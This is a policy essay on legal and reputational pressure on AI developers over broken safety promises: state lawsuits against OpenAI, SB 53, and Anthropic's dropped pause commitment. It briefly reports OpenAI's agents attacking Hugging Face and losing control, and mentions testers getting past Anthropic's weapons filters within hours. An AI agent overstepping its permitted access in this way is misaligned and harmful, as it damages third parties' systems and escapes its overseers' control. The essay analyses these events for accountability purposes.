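The state may have had several reasons for leaving SB 53 out:

- The attack caused no known injuries, so it did not count as a reportable loss of control.
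- The law's ban on false statements is narrow and has a good-faith exception.
- The state would have to show that the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was also binding under the separate framework it published for SB 53.
- SB 53 mainly offers fines, and Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI works.

The choice makes the state's job harder in one way. Under SB 53, the state would only have to show that OpenAI departed from its framework, without arguing about whether the company's statements were puffery or who their audience was. The choice also means this case may leave the most important questions about SB 53 unanswered, such as how strictly a judge will read a company's framework. A case based on a watchdog allegation like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune covered in February, would test the law more directly.

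The complaint leaves out SB 53, but that does not mean the state found that OpenAI complied with it. The state can ask to amend the complaint, and it may learn much more about OpenAI's compliance once it can question employees under oath.

OpenAI had also made promises to Bonta's own office. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), when he accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025, he said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A year later he accused the company of doing the opposite. An agreement negotiated with the state ought to be easier to enforce than a blog post, but "prioritized" is nearly as vague as "robust", and the caption doesn't cite the agreement either.

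### Florida and the other states

Other states went to court before California, in cases mostly about ChatGPT's effect on its users. Florida sued on June 1, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state also sued Sam Altman, whom its Attorney General wants to hold personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

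Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI uses a well-known episode from the company's compliance record. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI spent only a week evaluating GPT-4o and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it".

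This is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, but weaker evidence that the hurry caused the harms Florida is suing over, which include violence and suicide. A longer test for help with biological weapons probably wouldn't have revealed that a chatbot encourages people's delusions. Florida needs to show that the missing week would have gone to the kind of testing that could have found the problem. OpenAI defended its safety protocols in a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*).

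Suing Altman could change behavior more than suing the company, because an executive who might have to pay personally has a stronger reason to listen when safety staff ask for another week. But Florida will have to tie him to particular decisions or statements, so its case depends on insiders and documents much more than a case against OpenAI alone would.

On October 14, eight more states filed coordinated suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. They describe a façade that included the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power.

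The age ratings may be better evidence than the pledge about computing power, because parents use them to make decisions and they describe the app as it is now. The pledge looks worse in a record of broken promises, but to call it deceptive, the states would need to show that OpenAI never meant to keep it or kept taking credit for it after abandoning it.

The eight suits also mention agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of them. Vinyas explains that most of the other states treat these incidents as something OpenAI hid from its customers, whereas California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the public as the victims. California's approach fits the attack better and also covers people who have never used ChatGPT.

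### Federal, European and investor cases

The Federal Trade Commission could bring a similar deception case covering the whole country. It can demand documents, and its settlements often put a company under supervision for 20 years. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Large fines come when a company violates an existing order, so a first case against an AI developer would matter mostly for the rules it imposed.

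The European Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived. It can also fine developers for ignoring its requests for information or giving misleading answers. Redacted and incomplete answers like those Bonta complained about would be grounds for a fine in Europe on their own. A case over the attack would be harder to bring there, because the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that its experimental models had not reached that point.

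Anthropic has faced a more serious threat of investor lawsuits since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement or omission in the offering documents without having to prove that Anthropic intended to mislead them. Buyers who sue under the general ban on securities fraud must prove intent or something close to it. Either way, investors normally need to have lost money, so a suit over a broken safety promise is unlikely to succeed if the share price didn't fall.

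Companies protect themselves by listing everything that might go wrong. Anthropic, for example, warned in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the insurance industry could cover. But a company can't safely describe something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had kept referring to earlier warnings about privacy and security risks without disclosing a flaw it had found in its Google+ social network. If an AI developer had lost control of its agents dozens of times and then warned investors only that it "could" lose control of them, it would face the same argument.

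Private plaintiffs can also use the warnings in their own lawsuits. Within days, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups quoted Anthropic's insurance warning as evidence that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX are knowingly endangering the public. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs such as these groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct, and they can't collect civil penalties.

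| Route | Main thing to prove | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company departed from its framework, or made a false statement the law covers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus restitution |
| Florida's deceptive-practices law | A deceptive or unfair practice | Up to $10,000 per violation |
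| Federal Trade Commission Act | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Usually no fine for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | A breach of a developer's duties, or a failure to cooperate | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Suit over a share offering | An important false statement or omission in the offering documents | Investors' losses |

### What the penalties amount to

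If a court found that OpenAI had violated SB 53 three times, once for each model that the Midas Project says the company released without the promised risk tiers, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. That is about 0.0004 percent of a $730 billion valuation, the same proportion as a $4 fine for someone with a net worth of $1 million.

The maximum penalty per violation is even smaller under the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500, while SB 53 allows 400 times as much. But California is suing two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group, so each violation that both committed could cost them $5,000 in total, and 600 such violations would match the $3 million. The number of violations depends on what the court counts as one, as the table shows with invented numbers of statements and customers.

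| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 20 | $100,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each California customer who received a misleading statement | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The law doesn't define a violation, so California courts decide case by case what counts as one. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court approved $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation, at $1,250 each, and the appeals court upheld about 240,000 of them. On that basis, a safety claim that OpenAI emailed to a million Californians could be very expensive, but one on a research page that a few hundred people opened would not be.

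A judge is unlikely to impose the $5 billion, because the $2,500 is a maximum and the court has to consider how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's wealth. Still, because of how violations are counted, anyone compiling a record should save the misleading statement and also note where the company published it, for how long and, if possible, how many people saw it.

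The state is also asking for any profits that came from the alleged violations. These would be hard to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing directly from attacking Hugging Face. The state would have to estimate what OpenAI saved by testing without better safeguards, or what it earned from customers who believed its assurances.

A court order could hurt OpenAI much more than the penalties. If a judge barred it from testing the models that are best at hacking without outside approval, for example, the delay to its research would matter far more than $3 million. Some of the other states want something close to this. Vinyas reports that their requests range from mandatory disclosure of incidents to a halt on developing or evaluating new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. California's request is less specific. The state asks the court to stop the unlawful practices and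 make OpenAI fix the nuisance, which leaves the hardest technical question, what counts as adequate containment, for later.

Delay favors OpenAI, because a case this large can easily take years and the models at issue will be obsolete long before it ends. Garrett Baker, commenting on Vinyas's post, doubts that the suit will have any effect unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial. To get one, Bonta would have to persuade the judge that he is reasonably likely to win, probably before he has seen most of OpenAI's internal records.

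## What goes wrong when companies are punished for broken promises

If OpenAI had said nothing about its safeguards, California would have had a much weaker deception claim, and the attack on Hugging Face would still have happened. Honesty pressure, meaning criticism or penalties for a gap between what a company says and what it does, generally has this weakness because it doesn't directly target dangerous conduct. A company can close the gap by behaving better or by promising less, and promising less is often easier.

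### Why use honesty pressure

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a company should keep its promises. A judge can fine a company for skipping a promised test without ruling on whether the model could have hurt anyone.

The November 2026 campaign against Anthropic relied on this. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. The signatories would probably struggle to agree on a single safety rule, since they include Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,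 2026).

The statement presses Anthropic on honesty, but it also condemns the company for racing to build AI that can improve itself. That charge is about danger, and it would be just as serious against a company that had never mentioned safety.

Voluntary promises also get much of their force from the pressure on companies to keep their word. Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the idea relied on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety, and did not require unbreakable commitments.

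### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise of this kind, which was to pause if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Second, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable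 state hackers "currently not possible".

| | Before the change | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | Anthropic pauses, with an exception if competitors create similar risks | No promise to pause |
| Protecting model weights from state hackers | Required at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Duties tied to capability levels | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
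| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | Every three to six months, covering some in-house models |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | In force | Still in force |

This was a lawful change, not a breach. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new text and its reasons before it would have had to pause. It has since revised the policy several times, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

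In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say they at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, but then it would have been tempted to claim that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think a company should be honest about its real constraints rather than keep a promise it won't follow.

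### The people who relied on the promise

Many people had believed the promise, and Anthropic's staff had encouraged them to. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear".

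Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining the limits in the policy, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user it is committed to never sharing private messages, then a week later uses a clause in its privacy policy to change the rule and share them all. He argued that the user would feel cheated even though the clause allowed the change.

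Habryka is right that "commit" means very little if the company can cancel the commitment whenever it becomes expensive. But the analogy makes Anthropic's conduct look worse than it was. The website in the example shares messages that people sent under the old rule, whereas Anthropic changed its rule before the rule required a pause.

The best evidence on this point comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose replies appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thomas thinks Hubinger's remark is a poor example, but accepts that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He says this "reflected pretty poor judgement and merits criticism".

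The harm from this is hard to measure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic used the commitments to dismiss its critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas agrees that the commitments helped somewhat with recruitment but doubts that they made regulation worse. Habryka adds that some people he knew supported racing China to powerful AI because they assumed Anthropic could stop China from stealing its models. He had told them this was unrealistic, and the policy no longer includes that promise.

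Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to keep the promise. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz thinks that admitting this early showed more integrity than quietly breaking the promise later. They want Anthropic to face consequences for making a promise it was never likely to keep. This is reasonable, because if breaking a promise has no consequences, nobody has a reason to believe the next one. But another company could easily conclude that Anthropic's mistake was to promise anything specific.

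### Fewer and vaguer promises

Karnofsky gives the most direct evidence that criticism can have this effect. He led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and says he was frustrated that many people treated any loosening of it as dishonorable. If he had expected that reaction, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy from the start. The same caution affected the new version. Anthropic wants outside reviewers to examine its risk reports as soon as possible, but the policy requires this only for extremely capable models, partly because Anthropic has little experience with such reviews and didn't want to make a promise it might regret.

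Karnofsky stands to benefit from gentler criticism, so his account isn't neutral. But he helped design these policies, and he says specifically what he would have done differently.

The Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 may be another example. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that this framework would satisfy the law and that its older, separate Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary. But when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it had supported "monetary penalties" for companies that failed to keep the commitments in their frameworks, and had cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what companies already did. A reader could easily have assumed that the state would soon enforce that policy.

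Gallagher argues that if the most safety-conscious company responds to a binding law by minimizing its commitments, the others will do the same. She calls the new document thinner, which is fair if she means that it requires less of Anthropic. But the document addresses a broader range of risks than version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. It covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic left out of the voluntary policy in February.

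Companies also have a respectable reason for keeping two documents. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. A company that wants to try an ambitious rule needs somewhere to write it down without risking a fine if the rule turns out badly. The drawback is that the public may not realize which promises the state can enforce. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it publicly abandoned its best-known commitment, which was in the voluntary document.

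None of this proves that penalties caused Anthropic to promise less. Avoiding a pause was a much stronger reason to drop the promise than avoiding a fine of at most $1 million. xAI removed its limit on dishonest answers ten months after releasing a model that broke it. That is consistent with a company learning not to publish numbers, but the test also had real flaws, so xAI might have dropped the limit anyway.

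If companies do promise less, laws will probably be weaker too. Karnofsky argues that legislators find it much easier to require something that AI developers already do, and CSIS found the same pattern in the state bills that have passed. Mowshowitz points out that this argument is awkward for Karnofsky, who is defending a policy with fewer commitments.

Some of the promises that companies stop making would be no loss, because the companies were always going to break them and the promises would have misled the people who relied on them. The promises worth protecting are those that a company would probably have kept but is now afraid to make.

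### Pressure to find that a model is safe

A company that has already made a strict promise can avoid breaking it, without changing its behavior, by deciding that its model hasn't reached the threshold where the promise applies.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds, for biological and similar weapons and for automated AI research, within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed hackers, which he saw no way to achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt pressure to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities and to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

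This pressure to conclude that a model is safe arises when a promise is hard to keep and breaking it would harm the company. Anthropic could have announced that a model was dangerous and then carried on if nobody minded broken promises, or added the safeguards if that had been easy.

Karnofsky's account shows that companies have a motive to bias their assessments, but it doesn't show a case of one doing so. One rough test is whether companies are more cautious when the required safeguards are practical to put in place. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high, but the safeguards were practical to use. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity,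 but it accepted weak evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Finding that the model had this autonomy would have required safeguards OpenAI didn't have. Both cases fit the theory that this motive biases assessments, but two cases aren't enough to establish it.

Karnofsky expects dropping the promise to make Anthropic's risk reports more honest, since the company no longer has to stop after a bad result. He is probably right that this removes one source of bias, but others remain, and an independent check is still needed. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who may not want to read that its latest model is dangerous. Months after the change, METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

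A better-designed promise could also reduce the pressure. If crossing a threshold first leads to an outside review, and more expensive duties follow only if the reviewers confirm the result, a company has much less to lose by admitting that it isn't sure.

### Keeping a bad rule

Pressure to keep its promises can also make a company follow a rule that is no longer useful. Karnofsky's main example is computer security, where Anthropic worked hard to meet its policy by preventing model weights from being stolen, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that it took effort away from ordinary, "unsexy" security measures that protect against many more kinds of attack. He also warns that staff who think a rule is unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

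Karnofsky considers one result of the same policy a partial success. Anthropic built filters that make it much harder to get help with chemical or biological weapons from its models. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and he believes they would not have cooperated as well without a public promise. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort. Habryka doubts that it achieved much, estimating that a determined person could get around any model's protections in roughly ten hours. A tester whose work he cited corrected him, saying the result concerned a chemical weapon, which the filters were not meant to cover. Getting past the biological filters later took about 40 hours, and the weakness has since been fixed.

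Karnofsky concludes that the best public goals are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to a 5K, which he would run faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. Unlike the filters, security against the best state hackers was not achievable.

The risk of rigidity seems smaller than the other risks, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody, including people who want the company to pause, thinks it should have paused only because it had promised to. Anthropic did change the rule. The main drawback was delay, since Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took him a year.

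Honesty also suffered that year. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company published two more versions of the old policy, in March and May 2025. Readers of those versions could not have known that the person leading work on the policy already wanted to abandon its central idea.

### The "wall of shame" problem

In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A reader suggested in response that a watchdog keep a public "wall of shame" of companies that backed out of safety promises, so that backing out would hurt them more.

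Zach Stein-Perlman, who was already tracking such cases, objected that a wall of shame would discourage companies from making promises that anyone could test. He also thought it would often shame the wrong company, because one that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any. The same problem arises when companies are compared by the share of their promises they keep, since a company that promises almost nothing can have a perfect record.

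The reader then proposed a table with a column for each company, a row for each thing companies ought to do, and a color in each cell:

| Color | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | The company does it |
| Orange | The company promised to do it but doesn't |
| Black | The company never even promised |

This ranks a broken promise above no promise, so a company can't improve its column by making no promises. It also gives full credit to a company that does the right thing without having promised to. Stein-Perlman called the table progress but thought it would soon show that nearly all commitments are too weak and vague to matter.

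Another problem is that the table rewards empty promises. A company could turn its whole column from black to orange just by promising everything on the list. A broken promise is better than silence if the company made a serious attempt to keep it, but worse if the company never meant to keep it and people relied on it. One solution is to give orange only for a limited time. If a company has done nothing a year after its deadline, the cell turns black, with a note that the company also misled people. The table would then separate how much a company does for safety from how far people can trust what it says.

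### Is Anthropic treated more harshly?

The campaign before Anthropic's share sale is a good test of Stein-Perlman's worry. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The Center singled out Anthropic, although the Future of Life Institute had given the company the highest safety grade in the industry four months earlier.

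The signatories include Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project; two leaders of the Future of Life Institute; and David Krueger, who helped grade companies for the institute's index. So some of the people who keep compliance records have also taken a public position against one of the companies. They should disclose this in future records, though the institute graded Anthropic highly, which does not suggest bias against it.

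The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is wrong about the February change, which the company announced publicly and explained at length. The claim fits the earlier change better, since Obsolete found that Anthropic's version history page didn't explicitly highlight that change, though the page linked to a document that discussed it. Calling a publicly announced retreat quiet is a serious mistake, because it removes a company's reason to be open.

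Elmore argues in *Anthropic delenda est* that Anthropic deserves special criticism because it does the same harm as every other company building superintelligence and, as a self-proclaimed "good guy", also makes people more willing to tolerate the whole industry. If she is right, a broken promise from Anthropic does damage that a company that made no promises couldn't do. But this would make Anthropic more misleading than its competitors, not more dangerous, and readers could easily confuse the two. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the distinction better in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

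One reader of Mowshowitz's post on the February change felt deceived by Anthropic and no longer takes its statements at face value. But the reader was also distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking safety promises than OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

That may be true of online criticism, but it isn't true of the law. California, Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to users and attacks by its agents, but also over what it said. Investors didn't punish Anthropic much either. It raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement came out.

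### A simple model

Penalties for broken promises discourage a company from making a promise when they raise its expected loss above its expected gain. Let *B* be what the company gains from the promise, such as customers' trust. Let *p* be the chance that it breaks the promise and someone proves it, and *C* the loss it would then suffer. The company makes the promise if *B* > *p* × *C*. If there is also a penalty, *S*, for staying silent, the company makes the promise if *B* + *S* > *p* × *C*.

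These numbers are invented for illustration. A clear promise is worth $10 million to the company. The company has a 40 percent chance of breaking it, and a breach has a 50 percent chance of being proven, so *p*, the chance of a proven breach, is 20 percent. A vague promise is worth only $2 million, but *p* is 1 percent. The table shows the company's expected gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Clear promise | Vague promise | Silence | Best choice |
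|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proven breach costs $30 million | +4 | +1.7 | 0 | Clear promise |
| A proven breach costs $100 million | −10 | +1 | 0 | Vague promise |
| The same, plus a $15 million penalty for silence | −10 | +1 | −15 | Vague promise |
| The same, but the penalty also applies to vague promises | −10 | −14 | −15 | Clear promise |

Raising the penalty for breaking a promise makes the company switch to a vague promise. Penalizing only silence doesn't help, because a vague promise avoids that penalty too. The company makes a clear promise again only when vagueness is penalized as heavily as silence.

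Better detection has the same drawback as a larger penalty because both raise *p* × *C*. If outsiders could prove every breach in the first row, *p* would rise to 40 percent and the clear promise would be worth −$2 million.

The company can also keep its word. If it cut the chance of a breach from 40 percent to 10 percent, *p* would fall to 5 percent, and a clear promise would be worth $5 million even when a proven breach costs $100 million. This is better than being vague as long as keeping the promise costs less than $4 million. Penalties therefore work well on promises that are cheap to keep, but they mostly discourage companies from making expensive ones, and Anthropic's promise to pause was about as expensive as a promise can be.

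SB 53's fine is too small to matter much in this model, because adding $1 million to the cost of a breach raises the expected cost of a clear promise by only $200,000. If companies are promising less because of the law, they are probably more worried about lawsuits, subpoenas and headlines than about the fine.

### Evidence from privacy policies and climate pledges

Website privacy policies are a much older example of this problem. Since the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission has treated a broken privacy promise as deception. No federal law required most American websites to have a privacy policy, so a cautious lawyer had good reason to keep promises few and general. In 2004, California began to penalize commercial websites that collected personal information without posting a policy.

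Researchers at Princeton, led by Ryan Amos, later collected more than a million privacy policies spanning more than two decades. They found that the typical policy had more than doubled in length and become somewhat harder to read. This is consistent with companies writing mainly to protect themselves, but new laws and more complicated websites could also explain it.

There is better evidence that a penalty for silence gets companies to publish something. Martin Degeling and colleagues followed more than 6,000 popular websites as Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In some countries, up to 15.7 percent of the sites added a privacy policy, and about 85 percent of all the sites then had one. The study counted policies and updates to them, so it can't show whether the promises were strong or kept.

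Companies have faced almost no penalty for breaking climate pledges. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu checked 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 and found that 9 percent had missed their target and another 31 percent had stopped mentioning it. The press reported on only three of the failures, and the companies that failed saw no significant fall in their share prices or environmental ratings, so *C* in the model was close to zero. *B* was positive, because announcing the targets had earned the companies better press and better ratings.

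In June 2024, Canada's Parliament required companies to have proper evidence for their environmental claims, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, promptly removed almost everything from its website. The following year, the Royal Bank of Canada cited the rules when it dropped a $500 billion target for sustainable finance. In November 2025, the government proposed to withdraw parts of the rules, arguing that the rules had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

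None of these studies measured how penalties for broken promises affect the number or clarity of the promises companies make. The Canadian cases are a good reason to take such an effect seriously, but the evidence for it is thin. Companies were abandoning climate targets in other countries too, and a company may cite a new law to excuse something it already wanted to do. Removing content from a website also doesn't show that a company changed how much it pollutes.

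### Remedies

The most important remedy is to require companies' promises to include certain minimum content, because companies then can't stay silent or be vague. This holds even if the requirement covers only the form of a promise and a few agreed levels.

The minimum would not protect promises that go beyond it, and those are the ones a company is most likely to drop. It makes sense to let companies keep a separate voluntary policy for more ambitious rules, provided readers can tell it apart from the legally binding framework. A legislature could require companies to mark which promises in the voluntary policy also appear in the framework. Under such a requirement, Anthropic's critics would have known in December 2025 whether the state could enforce the promise to pause.

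Leniency for companies that report their own breaches would reduce the temptation to hide them. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers a useful model. It waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that reported themselves to the agency went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance.

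The same researchers found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Leniency only appeals to companies that expect to get caught, and SB 53 provides for no routine inspections. California would therefore need better verification before discounted fines could encourage much self-reporting. Watchdogs can offer leniency sooner. When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished some tests late, a fair record would have included both the breach and credit for reporting it.

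The easiest remedy is for companies to publish their reasons for weakening a policy, which SB 53 already requires for material changes to a framework. Readers can then judge each change on its merits. This fits Karnofsky's view that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. The company should show the old wording beside the new and state how close its models were to the old threshold. Anthropic's leaders expected that they might reach theirs within two years, and anyone deciding whether to believe the promise would have wanted to know that.

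Companies also need to give their reasons earlier. They could announce a change once leadership is seriously considering a full draft. Requiring an announcement whenever an employee suggests dropping a rule would be too much, because companies should be free to discuss bad ideas in private. Thomas says that many Anthropic employees could read something close to the final version for at least three months before its release. If Anthropic had published that draft in November 2025, people deciding whether to work there, invest in it or support its preferred laws would have known that it would probably soon drop its promise to pause.
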